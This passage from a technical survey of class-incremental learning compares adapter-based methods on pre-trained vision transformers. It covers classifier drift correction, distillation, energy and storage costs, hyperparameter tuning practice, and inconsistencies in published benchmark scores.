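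The random mask is a better comparison. On ten tasks it scores only 0.51 points below the learned mask, which is about CLARE's standard deviation between class orders. On short sequences, the benefit seems to come from letting each task change only a few unused weights, and it hardly matters which ones. Searching for important weights adds five passes of training per task for little or no gain.

Over 100 tasks, the gap grows to 5.65 points, too large for class order to explain. It probably grows because late tasks get so few weights. The hundredth task selects about 370 of the 7,400 still free, and a random draw could easily miss the useful ones. An early task gets tens of thousands, so even a random selection probably includes enough useful ones. Selecting by movement without the L1 penalty closes about two thirds of the gap, and adding the penalty closes the rest.

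The version with separate training starts every task from the untrained adapter and combines the updates afterwards. It reaches only 32.33% accuracy on ImageNet-R, which suggests that CLARE depends heavily on each task building on the previous ones. If two tasks need the same feature raised by 1, each can learn the full change in different weights when trained separately, and adding the updates raises the feature by 2. When the second task starts from the shared adapter, the change is already there. ACMap averages its adapters instead of adding them, and merges them much more successfully.

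## Training one shared adapter and updating its classifier

CLARE protects old weights, but the features for old classes can still change and leave its classifier out of date. Other methods let the features change by training the whole shared adapter on every task, then correct what the classifier has stored about old classes. If the correction works, training on new tasks can improve the features without separate adapters to protect the old ones.

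### SSIAT moves the old class means

*Semantically-Shifted Incremental Adapter-Tuning is A Continual ViTransformer* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SSIAT, which trains the same adapter on each task in turn without penalizing changes to it. The loss covers only the current task's classes, to reduce recency bias. With this training alone, a shared adapter reached a final accuracy of 89.29% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. An unprotected shared adapter trained by Zhou, Sun and colleagues reached only 49.32%. They used 20 tasks, which is harder, but the choice of loss probably explains much of the difference.

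The kind of module also matters. Under the same training, modules that rescale and shift the backbone's activations finished at 74.91%, while prompts inserted in every layer finished at 55.21%.

After each task, SSIAT updates its classifier in four steps:

1. It runs the current images through the adapter as it was before the task and as it is now, and records how far each image's features moved.
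2. For each old class, it averages these movements, giving more weight to images whose earlier features lay close to the class's prototype.
3. It adds the average to the prototype.
4. It draws synthetic features around all the prototypes and trains a single classifier on them.

The weight of image i for old class c is

exp(−‖φ_old(x_i) − p_c‖ / 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the class's features. Suppose the cat prototype is (3, 1), and the current task has one lion image and one truck image. The lion's features moved by (1, 1) and the truck's by (−1, 0). If the lion gets 90% of the weight because it started close to the cats, the estimated shift is (0.8, 0.9) and the cat prototype moves to (3.8, 1.9). ACMap moves all the classes of an old task by the same amount, but SSIAT can move cats and dogs differently. It corrects only their means, though, and leaves the stored spread of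 each class as it was.

The weighting comes from semantic drift compensation (SDC), a 2020 method for networks without pre-training. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) describes SDC and several successors as different ways to carry stored class statistics from the old feature space into the new one.

On ImageNet-A split into ten tasks, SSIAT's accuracy without the final classifier training was 57.91%. Training the classifier on synthetic features drawn around the outdated prototypes raised it to 59.78%, and moving the prototypes before drawing the features raised it to 62.43%.

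### One linear map for all the statistics

Dopico-Castro and colleagues use a ridge regression classifier like RanPAC's, but without the random projection. Its two running sums are

G = Σ zᵀz

M = Σ zᵀy

Here z is an image's feature vector, written as a row and scaled to length 1, and y is its label. M is the matrix called C in the description of RanPAC. Both sums become outdated when the adapter changes.

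To correct them, Dopico-Castro and colleagues assume that training changed the features of all images by the same linear map P, so that z_new = z_old P. Substituting this into the sums gives

G ← PᵀGP

M ← PᵀM

If the assumption holds, these are exactly the sums that the old images would produce now. Old images aren't needed to find P either, because the current images can go through both versions of the adapter. The method fits P by minimizing

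‖Z_old P − Z_new‖² + μ‖P − I‖²

Z_old and Z_new contain the features of the current images before and after training, one row per image. The second term pulls P towards the identity matrix I, which would leave the statistics unchanged. Fitting P takes one matrix calculation per task and no gradient descent.

This example uses two features, omits the scaling to length 1 and the pull towards the identity, and treats the classifier's own penalty as almost zero. A cat image from the first task had features (2, 0), so G has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), and the cat column of M is (2, 0). The second task has two cow images. Training changes the features of one from (1, 1) to (1, 2) and leaves those of the other at (0, 1). The linear map that fits both images has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so it adds the first feature to the second.

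The same map would move the cat from (2, 0) to (2, 2). Applying it to the stored sums makes both rows of G (4, 4) and changes the cat column to (2, 2). An image at (2, 2) would give the same values. The method then adds the cows' new features and solves for the classifier.

| Scores for the cat image at (2, 2) | Cat | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| Old statistics left unchanged | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Old statistics corrected | 0.89 | 0.00 |

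The new features separate the two classes well, but the uncorrected classifier labels the cat a cow. After the correction, it labels the cat and both cow images correctly.

The full method weights classes so that each has equal influence, which requires a separate version of G for every class. To save space, Dopico-Castro and colleagues approximate each version from a covariance matrix shared by all classes and the four main directions of variation in that class. They also transform these stored statistics with P.

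### Measuring how out of date the classifier is

When a model that keeps training loses accuracy, its features may have become worse, or its classifier may describe features that no longer exist. Zhou and colleagues' experiment of training APER's adapter on more tasks could not separate the two explanations. Dopico-Castro and colleagues do so with a test that breaks the rules of class-incremental learning. After the last task, they keep the final adapter and refit the classifier on the training images of all tasks. The obsolescence gap is the accuracy after refitting minus the actual final accuracy:

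O = A_refit − A_T

Without the linear correction or any limit on drift, the gap on ImageNet-R was 2.2 points. After refitting, the trained features beat those of an adapter frozen after the first task by more than two points, but the actual accuracy was barely above the frozen adapter's. Further training therefore improved the features, but outdated statistics cancelled almost all of the benefit.

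Tan, Zhou and colleagues had found the same improvement in features two years earlier. They trained a classifier on all the images using three versions of the features, with these results:

| Dataset | No adapter | Adapter trained on first task | Adapter trained on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.08 | 91.33 | 92.57 |
| ImageNet-R | 68.42 | 78.02 | 82.02 |
| ImageNet-A | 33.71 | 63.53 | 65.96 |
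| CUB | 86.77 | 89.27 | 89.86 |

Training the adapter on later tasks adds 4.0 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.6 on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Most of these differences are small, and they are roughly the most that continued training could add even if a classifier of the same kind were updated perfectly.

A model can still forget when the gap is zero. Refitting can't restore information that the features have lost, and it doesn't make similar classes easier to tell apart. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good features, since an adapter that never changes has no gap.

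### Why the correction needs distillation

The linear correction alone halved the obsolescence gap on ImageNet-R, but on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it lowered final accuracy by 2.3 points compared with leaving the statistics unchanged. Dopico-Castro and colleagues attribute the drop to drift too large for a linear map to describe.

The longer task sequence on CIFAR-100 probably contributed. Statistics from the first task pass through 19 successive maps, so errors can build up, and each map is fitted to images of only five classes. ImageNet-R uses nine maps, each fitted to images of 20 classes.

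The penalty on P also limits the correction. If the drift is exactly linear, the fitted map recovers a fraction e / (e + μ) of the drift along a direction, where e is the eigenvalue of Z_oldᵀZ_old for that direction and measures how far the current images' features spread from zero along it. Dopico-Castro and colleagues set μ to the average e over all directions. The map therefore recovers 91% of the drift where e is ten times the average, 50% where it equals the average, and 9% where it is a tenth of the average. Adding more images of the same kind doesn't help, because μ grows with e. The penalty prevents erratic corrections where there is little evidence, but it leaves a large error when the drift is large.

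Distillation reduces the drift itself. While the adapter trains, Dopico-Castro and colleagues add this penalty for each current image:

β‖φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)‖²

LwF compares the old and new networks' class probabilities, whereas this loss compares their features. Old images are no longer available, but their features come from the same adapter, so limiting how far the features of current images move should also limit how far those of old images move. The remaining drift is small enough that a map close to the identity can describe it. With both distillation and the linear correction, the gap disappeared and continued training performed better than freezing. However, a large β would also stop the adapter from learning.

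Tan, Zhou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about distillation. In their tests on ImageNet-R, unconstrained training gave higher accuracy overall and on new classes. They found that two tasks were sensitive to much the same adapter weights, and argue that protecting those weights for old tasks makes new ones harder to learn. SSIAT may also tolerate more drift because it estimates each old class's movement separately. But *Representation-Steered Incremental Adapter-Tuning for Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* describes a successor, RSIAT, that brings back a milder constraint by aligning old and new features through a small temporary network. Over three class orders on ImageNet-R, RSIAT's final accuracy was 82.69%, against 79.65% for SSIAT. It also shapes the features in other ways, so alignment may not account for the whole gain.

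### When there are too few images to fit a map

*Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (Rao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests drift correction and distillation separately on four datasets. Its method, SLDC, keeps training a single set of LoRA updates. It stores a mean and covariance matrix for every class, transforms both after each task, and trains the classifier on synthetic features. One version transforms them with a linear map, and another adds a small nonlinear network to the map but penalizes relying on it too much.

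The table gives final accuracy in percent after ten tasks, with the backbone pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. Cars is the Stanford Cars dataset.

| Version | CUB | Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 76.57 | 54.53 | 83.14 | 68.56 |
| Linear map | 71.49 | 46.78 | 87.45 | 76.85 |
| Weakly nonlinear map | 78.65 | 74.07 | 88.69 | 77.05 |
| Distillation only | 86.75 | 75.62 | 88.03 | 74.04 |
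| Distillation and linear map | 83.76 | 73.71 | 91.21 | 79.56 |
| The same, with extra images | 87.18 | 80.61 | 91.36 | 79.78 |
| Trained on all classes together | 88.43 | 83.79 | 93.56 | 82.74 |

The linear map improves results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R but worsens them on CUB and Cars. A map between two sets of 768 features has 589,824 entries, and a CUB task has only about 600 images for fitting them. To allow for this, SLDC mixes the fitted map with the identity, giving the identity a weight of exp(−n/768) for a task of n images. That weight is about 46% on CUB, 35% on Cars, 4% on ImageNet-R and less than 1% on CIFAR-100. Evidently it was still too low for the two small datasets, CUB and Cars.

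Distillation alone adds 10 points on CUB and 21 on Cars, more than any correction adds without distillation. Combining it with the linear map still lowers accuracy on both datasets. The map becomes useful there when Rao, Xu and colleagues also fit it on unlabelled images from other sources. The exemplar-free rule allows this because none of the extra images comes from an earlier task. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, distillation and the linear map work better together than either does alone, even without extra images.

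A fully nonlinear map without distillation reduced accuracy on CUB to 68.32%, lower than the linear map achieved, despite being more flexible. Rao, Xu and colleagues found that such a network overfits the current images and transforms the old classes' statistics badly.

*Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Rao, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents HopDC, which keeps a fixed set of unlabelled images, called anchors. Instead of fitting a map, it moves each class's statistics according to how the anchors most similar to that class move. This resembles SSIAT's weighted average, but the anchors needn't come from the current task. Rao, Ha and colleagues object that learned maps need an extra round of optimization, though this hardly applies to the linear map of Dopico-Castro and colleagues, which takes a single calculation.

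Distillation can also focus on the feature changes that could alter the classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier's weights are (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog. If an image's features move by (1, 1), both scores rise by 1 and the choice between cat and dog stays the same. If they move by (1, −1), the cat score rises and the dog score falls, which could change the predicted label. Ordinary feature distillation penalizes both movements equally. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPR, which penalizes the second movement far more than the first.

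A shared rise in old scores could still change the choice between a cat and a new class, such as a cow. DPR addresses this by correcting the old statistics with a map like P and a constant shift, then retraining a classifier over all the classes. After ten tasks on a subset of ImageNet, it scored 6.24 points higher than BiCyc, an earlier drift-correction method. Zhu and colleagues tested networks that start from a small first task, where features must change a lot. Their results therefore don't show how much selective distillation would add to an adapter on a pre-trained backbone, whose features are already useful.

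### Frozen, separate and shared adapters in one rerun

Dopico-Castro and colleagues compared the designs over ten class orders, using the same backbone and adapters of the same width in the same blocks. The table gives mean final accuracy in percent. The shared adapter uses distillation and the linear correction.

| Method | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | VTAB, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
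| No adapter | 65.3 | 86.2 | 92.8 |
| Frozen after first task | 79.3 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| EASE | 75.4 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| SEMA | 73.1 | 82.8 | 87.5 |
| TUNA | 78.9 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| SLDC | 79.1 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| Shared adapter | 80.4 | 91.0 | 94.2 |

The shared adapter has the highest accuracy on all three datasets. Its lead over every other method is statistically significant on each dataset, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the class orders. The lead over TUNA ranges from 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 to 1.8 on VTAB.

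Its lead over freezing the adapter after the first task is also small, at 1.1 points on ImageNet-R, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on VTAB. On ImageNet-R, training the adapter on the first task adds 14.0 points over the unadapted backbone, and training it on the nine later tasks adds only 1.1 more. The frozen adapter also beats TUNA on ImageNet-R and VTAB, and EASE on all three datasets. For a simpler system, one could stop training the adapter after the first task and lose about a point on these benchmarks.

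Much of the comparison is therefore between classifiers. On VTAB, the frozen adapter reaches 93.7% with ridge regression, while APER's frozen adapter reached 84.35% with class means in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The rerun also uses EASE and TUNA with their own classifiers, so if they score lower than a shared adapter with a better classifier, the number of adapters may not be the reason. A better test would give separate adapters an equally good classifier.

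SLDC also trains a single adapter, and it is never more than 1.3 points behind. It still trails the frozen adapter slightly on ImageNet-R and VTAB, so training on every task doesn't always beat stopping early.

### Energy and storage

The methods differ much more in the computing resources they use than in accuracy. Dopico-Castro and colleagues measured resource use after ten tasks on ImageNet-R, using an RTX 4090 graphics card. Storage includes everything a method keeps besides the backbone, and energy is the amount needed to classify 1,000 images.

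| Method | Passes per image | Storage (MB) | Time per image (ms) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 10 | 14.6 | 49.6 | 4,754 |
| SEMA | 1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 479 |
| TUNA | 11 | 461.6 | 48.8 | 5,252 |
| SLDC | 1 | 452.7 | 5.3 | 458 |
| Shared adapter | 1 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 456 |

TUNA uses 11.5 times as much energy as the shared adapter, roughly in proportion to its 11 passes through the backbone. SEMA runs several adapters in a single pass and uses only 5% more energy than the shared adapter. The shared adapter therefore saves energy by avoiding repeated passes, and a frozen adapter would do the same. These figures exclude training.

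Storage depends mainly on the classifier's statistics. SLDC and TUNA keep a full covariance matrix for each of the 200 classes, which takes about 450 MB. The shared adapter's compressed statistics take about a sixtieth of that space. SLDC and TUNA use their covariance matrices only to train the classifier, so the matrices could be deleted, but only after the model has finished learning.

### Mixing domains within tasks

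Dopico-Castro and colleagues also tested what happens when VTAB's five tasks no longer match its five visual domains. They split each domain's ten classes into k groups and gave the groups to different tasks, so that each task contained classes from k domains. With k = 1, one task has all the pets and another has all the flowers. With k = 5, every task has two classes from each domain. The classes and the number of tasks are the same for every k.

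They also built an idealized system that has one adapter per domain and is given the domain of every image, so it avoids the adapter-selection errors of MOS and TUNA. The table shows how much accuracy each system lost as the domains became more mixed.

| System | Loss in final accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| One adapter per domain, domain given | 13.4 |
| EASE | 8.6 |
| TUNA | 1.1 |
| Shared adapter | 0.6 |

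When each domain appears in a single task, the pet adapter trains once and its classifier's statistics stay valid. When pets appear in five tasks, the adapter trains five times, and the statistics for earlier breeds go out of date unless they are updated. This lowers accuracy even when the system knows which adapter to use. Dopico-Castro and colleagues confirmed this explanation by applying their linear correction to the idealized system, which restored its accuracy.

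EASE's adapters stay frozen, so it must have lost accuracy for a different reason. When tasks mix domains, two similar dog breeds can end up in different tasks, and EASE then has to compare their scores across adapters. In the usual VTAB split, one adapter learns to separate all the pets.

TUNA's small loss is weak evidence for using separate adapters. Dopico-Castro and colleagues describe its task adapters as snapshots of one adapter that trains on all the tasks, so TUNA's adapters share much more with each other than EASE's do.

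Dopico-Castro and colleagues conclude that isolating knowledge in separate adapters helps only when tasks are clearly distinct. Their experiment supports the claim that isolation doesn't help when tasks are less distinct, because the separate adapters of EASE and the idealized system did much worse once the domains were mixed. There is less support for the claim that isolation helps when tasks are distinct, because the shared adapter beat both EASE and TUNA on VTAB in the rerun, and the idealized system relied on domain labels that a class-incremental model would not have.

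The experiment used three class orders, one backbone and only five tasks. The unadapted backbone also already reaches 92.8% on VTAB, which leaves little room for any adapter to improve on it. Domains further from the backbone's training data, such as medical scans, might conflict more within a shared adapter.

### Conditioning one adapter on the task

A shared adapter can also treat images from different tasks differently. FACET, the method in *One Adapter, Many Tasks*, first predicts which task an image comes from. Small classifiers in the blocks make this prediction by choosing the task with the lowest entropy, much as TUNA chooses an adapter. FACET then uses the prediction to rescale and mix the values in the adapter's hidden layer, just before the adapter expands them to 768 numbers. All tasks share the adapter's main weights, and the adjustment for each task takes few parameters.

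FACET limits drift with a form of distillation that takes the task into account. For a new cow image, it might pick the cat task at random and process the cow as if it belonged to that task, once with the old adapter and once with the new one. It then penalizes the difference between the resulting features. This protects how the adapter processes images under the cat setting and requires no cat images.

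On ImageNet-R split into 20 tasks, a plain shared adapter had a final accuracy of 48.75%. Adding the task-dependent adjustment raised this to 60.02%, then adding distillation raised it to 78.23%, and smaller refinements brought it to 79.97%. With distillation and the refinements but without the adjustment, accuracy was 65.39%.

This seems to contradict the success of the simpler shared adapter in the 2026 rerun, but the two experiments treat the classifier differently. Like MOS and TUNA, FACET trains its classifier on synthetic features, apparently without correcting the stored statistics for drift. An up-to-date classifier may therefore have provided some of the accuracy gained from the task-dependent adjustment. With that correction, the simpler adapter comes close to FACET, reaching 80.4% on ImageNet-R in ten tasks against FACET's 80.66%, and 91.0% on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks against FACET's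 91.31%.

FACET often predicts the wrong task. The table shows how this affects final accuracy on ImageNet-R, in percent.

| Tasks | Task predicted correctly | Accuracy with predicted task | With correct task given | With wrong task always given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.83 | 80.66 | 86.38 | 77.54 |
| 20 | 49.05 | 79.97 | 81.62 | 75.49 |
| 50 | 15.21 | 76.63 | 78.72 | 76.47 |

With 50 tasks, assigning every image a wrong task lowers accuracy by only 0.16 points, so FACET is far less vulnerable to selection errors than a system that depends on finding the right adapter. But this also means that predicting the task contributes almost nothing on that sequence, and any gain from conditioning there must come mostly from its effect on training.

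*One Adapter, Many Tasks* also reports that stronger distillation reduced forgetting but, past a certain point, lowered final accuracy across all classes. On the 20-task split, raising the distillation weight from 0 to 8 reduced forgetting on the first task from 36.0 to 13.3 points. Final accuracy peaked at a weight of 2 and was 1.3 points lower at 4, although forgetting was still falling.

FACET has been tested on much longer task sequences than the linear correction. On OmniBenchmark-1K split into 200 tasks, its final accuracy was 65.95%, compared with 63.51% for MOS, 61.53% for APER and 59.14% for TUNA. It processed a batch of 32 images in 37 milliseconds, while TUNA took 6.3 seconds. Dopico-Castro and colleagues tested the linear correction on no more than 20 tasks, so it is unknown whether distillation would keep the errors of their linear maps small over 200.

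## Testing the published rankings: retuned settings, class orders and pre-training data

Many of the leads in the tables above are smaller than two points. A method's score can change by more than that when researchers choose different training settings, put the classes in a different order or copy a number from the wrong split.

### Why tuning on the test sequence breaks the rules

Before training starts, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and adapter width. Developers usually train on the whole sequence of tasks with each of many combinations of settings, then report the accuracy of the best one on the same sequence. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024) call this unrealistic, because in practice a learner can train on the data only once.

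The developer must set the learning rate before training on the first of 20 tasks, but this procedure chooses it using results from tasks 2 to 20. Trying another value requires going back to the first task's images, which are no longer available under the exemplar-free rule. Information from later tasks therefore affects training on earlier ones through the choice of settings, even though the model stores no old images.

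In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) found that the settings in many papers were also chosen using the test images instead of a separate validation set, so part of a reported score may come from settings that happen to suit those images.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

To avoid this, Cha and Cho chose the settings on one dataset and measured accuracy on another. Cha and Cho published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. With pre-trained backbones, they tested three prompt methods (L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt) along with APER, RanPAC and EASE. For each method, they took these steps:

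1. Draw 30 random combinations of settings and train with each one on five class orders of the tuning dataset.
2. Keep the combination with the highest harmonic mean of final and average accuracy.
3. Train with those settings on five class orders of the test dataset, split into the same number of tasks.

The tests used CUB's bird photographs, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Some tests split a dataset into two halves of 100 classes each, one for tuning and the other for testing on similar images of different classes. The table shows final accuracy in percent after ten tasks, always on the half not used for tuning.

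| Method | ImageNet-R, tuned on ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R, tuned on birds | Birds, tuned on birds | Birds, tuned on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.35 | 70.11 | 66.15 | 63.71 |
| DualPrompt | 69.97 | 68.29 | 67.20 | 66.66 |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.17 | 70.35 | 68.37 | 66.98 |
| APER | 72.84 | 72.73 | 86.76 | 85.26 |
| RanPAC | 80.70 | 80.40 | 90.60 | 91.09 |
| EASE | 78.33 | 63.36 | 85.86 | 79.70 |

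RanPAC ranks first in every column. EASE ranks second on ImageNet-R with settings tuned on the other half of ImageNet-R, but last with settings tuned on bird images. EASE loses 15 points from that change, while no other method loses more than two.

RanPAC had the highest final accuracy in 15 of the 20 pairings of tuning and test data, counting both ten-task and 20-task splits. APER, which trains only one adapter, beat EASE in 15 pairings, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

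### Too few updates for EASE

The settings that Cha and Cho list suggest that EASE did so badly with the settings tuned on birds because they gave it too few updates. Tuning on ten tasks of birds led to a learning rate of 0.03, 15 passes over the data and batches of 128 images. Tuning on 20 tasks of ImageNet-R led to the same learning rate, number of passes, adapter width and α, but batches of 16, which give eight times as many updates. The only other relevant difference was a slight change in weight decay. With the smaller batches, EASE reached 75.16% on the ImageNet-R test half in 20 tasks, almost 12 points more than in ten tasks with the settings tuned on birds, although longer sequences are usually harder.

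EASE's 63.36% also had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points across class orders. Classifying by class means on an unadapted backbone gives the same final accuracy in every order, so this small spread suggests that the adapters had hardly changed the features. Training hardly changes the features of bird images, so settings that train the adapters thoroughly would score little better in a search on birds.

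Chance may have contributed too. EASE has hundreds of thousands of possible combinations of settings, and the search tried 30. For APER on the same bird data, the search picked 25 passes with a batch size of 24, which gives many more updates. Cha and Cho did not repeat the search with new random draws, so another search might have found better settings for EASE. The 15-point loss shows a risk of tuning EASE on unsuitable data, but it is weak evidence against separate adapters in general.

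### RanPAC's occasional collapse

RanPAC usually had the best mean, but some of its runs failed badly. With 20 tasks and settings from ImageNet-R, its final accuracy on ImageNet-A averaged 38.53% with a standard deviation of 31.11 points, which would fit three runs near 64% and two near zero. In the same setup on the bird test half, it averaged 73.73% with a standard deviation of 31.52 points, which would fit four runs near 89% and one near 11%.

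Average accuracy over the sequence stayed much higher, at 67.65% and 89.58%, so in some runs the classifier must have worked after most tasks and failed after the last one. Cha and Cho attribute the low scores to instability on certain tasks but do not investigate it further.

The ridge penalty λ is a plausible cause, since RanPAC searches for it after each task and can go as low as 10⁻⁸. On ImageNet-A, the retuned version had 15,000 random features but only about 6,000 training images. Because there are fewer images than features, the matrix G has no inverse, and adding a tiny λ can make the calculated weights very inaccurate. Searching for λ again with the next task's images could repair the classifier, which would explain why the average accuracy stayed high.

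### Prompt methods and older networks

According to Cha and Cho, earlier comparisons showed each new prompt method gaining 7 to 10 points over the one before on CUB, a bird dataset. On the half of CUB used for testing, split into ten tasks, L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt finished within 2.3 points of each other, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.7 points. With 20 tasks, DualPrompt beat the newer CODA-Prompt, 59.83% to 58.16%. On ImageNet-R with 20 tasks and settings chosen on the full CUB dataset, L2P beat both newer methods.

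Networks trained from scratch showed a similar pattern. The FOSTER and MEMO papers had reported small leads over the older DER. On 100 ImageNet classes that Cha and Cho had not used for tuning, DER finished at 70.23% accuracy, FOSTER at 61.46% and MEMO at 61.94%.

One table in the study seems to be mislabeled. It lists APER at 71.21% on CUB with its original settings, but APER reached 85.90% on CUB with settings from ImageNet-R. All six scores in the table look more like ImageNet-R results. If they are, the study's evidence that retuning improved on the original settings is not valid, but the transfer results do not depend on that table.

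The study does not include MOS, TUNA, SAEF or any adapter that keeps training on all tasks. It also uses the same number of tasks for tuning and testing, which Cha and Cho acknowledge as a limitation. This may favor EASE, because the combined weight of its other adapters grows with the number of tasks.

### SEMA's two scores

SEMA's scores in *CLARE* and in the rerun by Dopico-Castro and colleagues differ by almost five points on each of two benchmarks. The table compares final accuracy from one class order with the mean and standard deviation over ten orders. The single-order scores for EASE and SEMA come from *CLARE*, and those for TUNA come from Wang and colleagues.

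| Method | Benchmark | One order | Ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 76.17 | 75.4 ± 0.4 |
| EASE | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 85.80 | 85.0 ± 0.4 |
| TUNA | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 79.42 | 78.9 ± 0.3 |
| TUNA | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 90.74 | 90.6 ± 0.2 |
| SEMA | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 77.84 | 73.1 ± 0.7 |
| SEMA | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 87.84 | 82.8 ± 1.0 |

EASE and TUNA score within a point of their earlier results. SEMA's scores differ from its earlier results by five to seven standard deviations, so class order is unlikely to explain the gap.

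However, the rerun tested a different version of SEMA. Dopico-Castro and colleagues kept each method's training recipe but gave every method adapters with a bottleneck of 16 in blocks 4 to 12, whereas SEMA normally adds adapters only in the last three blocks. The rerun's version had 2.24 million extra parameters on ImageNet-R, while SEMA's developers reported 0.62 million on a longer split of the same dataset. *CLARE* used SEMA's official implementation.

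Some of the scores in *CLARE* are also odd. Two consecutive entries for SEMA are both 77.84%, its final accuracy on ImageNet-R with ten tasks and its average accuracy with 20. On CIFAR-100, SEMA scores 86.75% with ten tasks and 87.84% with 20, although most methods in the table do worse on the longer sequence.

Therefore, neither paper shows that the other's figure is wrong. The disagreement has little effect on SEMA's rank, because even its higher scores are below the 79.3% and 90.2% achieved by the adapter that Dopico-Castro and colleagues froze after the first task.

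### The same scores under different splits

Other conflicts arise because papers attribute identical results to different task splits. The EASE paper reports an average accuracy of 70.84% and a final accuracy of 57.86% on ObjectNet for 20 tasks of ten classes. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues list the same figures for ten tasks of 20 classes. The scores for L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt, SimpleCIL and APER also match.

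How the classes are split into tasks doesn't affect SimpleCIL's final accuracy, but it does affect its average accuracy, because the split determines when the tests take place. On ImageNet-R, the average is 62.58% with 40 tasks and 61.26% with ten. On ObjectNet, the average is 65.45% under both split labels, so at least one label is probably wrong, but the tables do not show which.

*CLARE* lists higher final accuracies than the repeated figures for ObjectNet split into ten tasks, with 59.37% for EASE and 57.41% for APER. This would be consistent with the repeated figures coming from the harder 20-task split, but separate runs can't prove it. If they did come from that split, TUNA's lead over EASE on ObjectNet would shrink from 8.5 points to about 7.

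APER has a similar problem on ImageNet-R. The original EASE comparison and *CLARE* both report an average of 72.35% and a final accuracy of 64.33% for it, but the first lists these scores under 40 tasks of five classes and the second under 20 tasks of ten. *CLARE* also reports 64.83% for 50 tasks, slightly more than for 20, even though APER's adapter then learns from only four classes instead of ten. The 20-task label therefore looks doubtful, but again the tables do not show which entry is wrong.

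A single paper can also contain conflicting results. Wang and colleagues report two results for TUNA on ImageNet-R. One has a final accuracy of 79.42% and an average accuracy of 84.22%, and the other has 80.95% and 85.90%. Their tables don't show which is right.

*CLARE* lists a final accuracy of 84.04% on ImageNet-R for a version in which each task takes 10% of the remaining weights. But it also reports a gain of 0.45 points over the standard version's 79.73%, which would make the score 80.18%. An accuracy of 84.04% would be exceptional for ImageNet-R in ten tasks, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

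### One shuffle of the classes

Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *CLARE* all shuffle the classes with the random seed 1993 for their main results. A seed is the starting number for a random-number generator, so the same seed produces the same class order each time. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Anchoring for CLIP-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) describes a fixed order as the standard protocol.

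Using the same class order for every method makes comparisons fairer, because all the methods are tested on the same tasks. But a method may happen to suit that order, and tuning its settings on that order can increase the advantage.

Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and the scores of each have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across class orders, like those of TUNA and the shared adapter on ImageNet-R. If the scores vary independently, the difference between them in a single order has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 points, so a lead of 0.8 points is only about two standard deviations from zero. Over ten orders, the standard deviation of the mean difference falls to 0.42 / √10, or about 0.13 points, so a mean lead of 0.4 points is fairly convincing. The difference varies less if both methods tend to score lower on the same orders.

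By that measure, a lead from a single class order, such as SAEF's 0.60 points over TUNA on ImageNet-R, could easily be due to chance. The shared adapter's 0.4-point lead over TUNA on CIFAR-100 is more reliable because it comes from ten orders. However, using ten orders accounts only for variation between orders. Dopico-Castro and colleagues do not explain how they chose their learning rate and distillation weight, and they did not retune the competing methods for the new adapter layout.

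Liu and colleagues plot only the means over their five ImageNet-R class orders, so the results do not show how much SAEF's lead varied from one order to another. *CLARE* reports the spread over three seeds. Its method averaged 79.48% on ImageNet-R in ten tasks, close to the 79.73% from seed 1993, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points.

A test of only five class orders can still include an outlier. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) tested a method that learns without labels on five orders. With a convolutional network on miniImageNet, a smaller image collection, four orders gave between 20.9% and 24.4% accuracy and the fifth gave 14.2%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies for the five orders were within about three points of each other. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) used 50 random task orders in each of several domains and found ranges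 of 2% to 22%, depending on the method and domain. Neither experiment used the adapter methods compared here, but the results show that sensitivity to order depends heavily on the method and the data.

### Classes the backbone already knows

The backbone's pre-training data may already include the classes that the adapter is meant to learn as new, or similar ones. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) describes a 2022 attempt to remove this overlap. Researchers manually removed 389 of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet collection because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, then pre-trained a network on the other 611.

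The 389 removals overstate the overlap with CIFAR-100, because Tiny-ImageNet consists of 200 ImageNet classes and would account for about half of them. But ImageNet-21K has many more classes than the standard collection, so a backbone trained on it may have learned CIFAR-100 classes that the smaller collection lacks.

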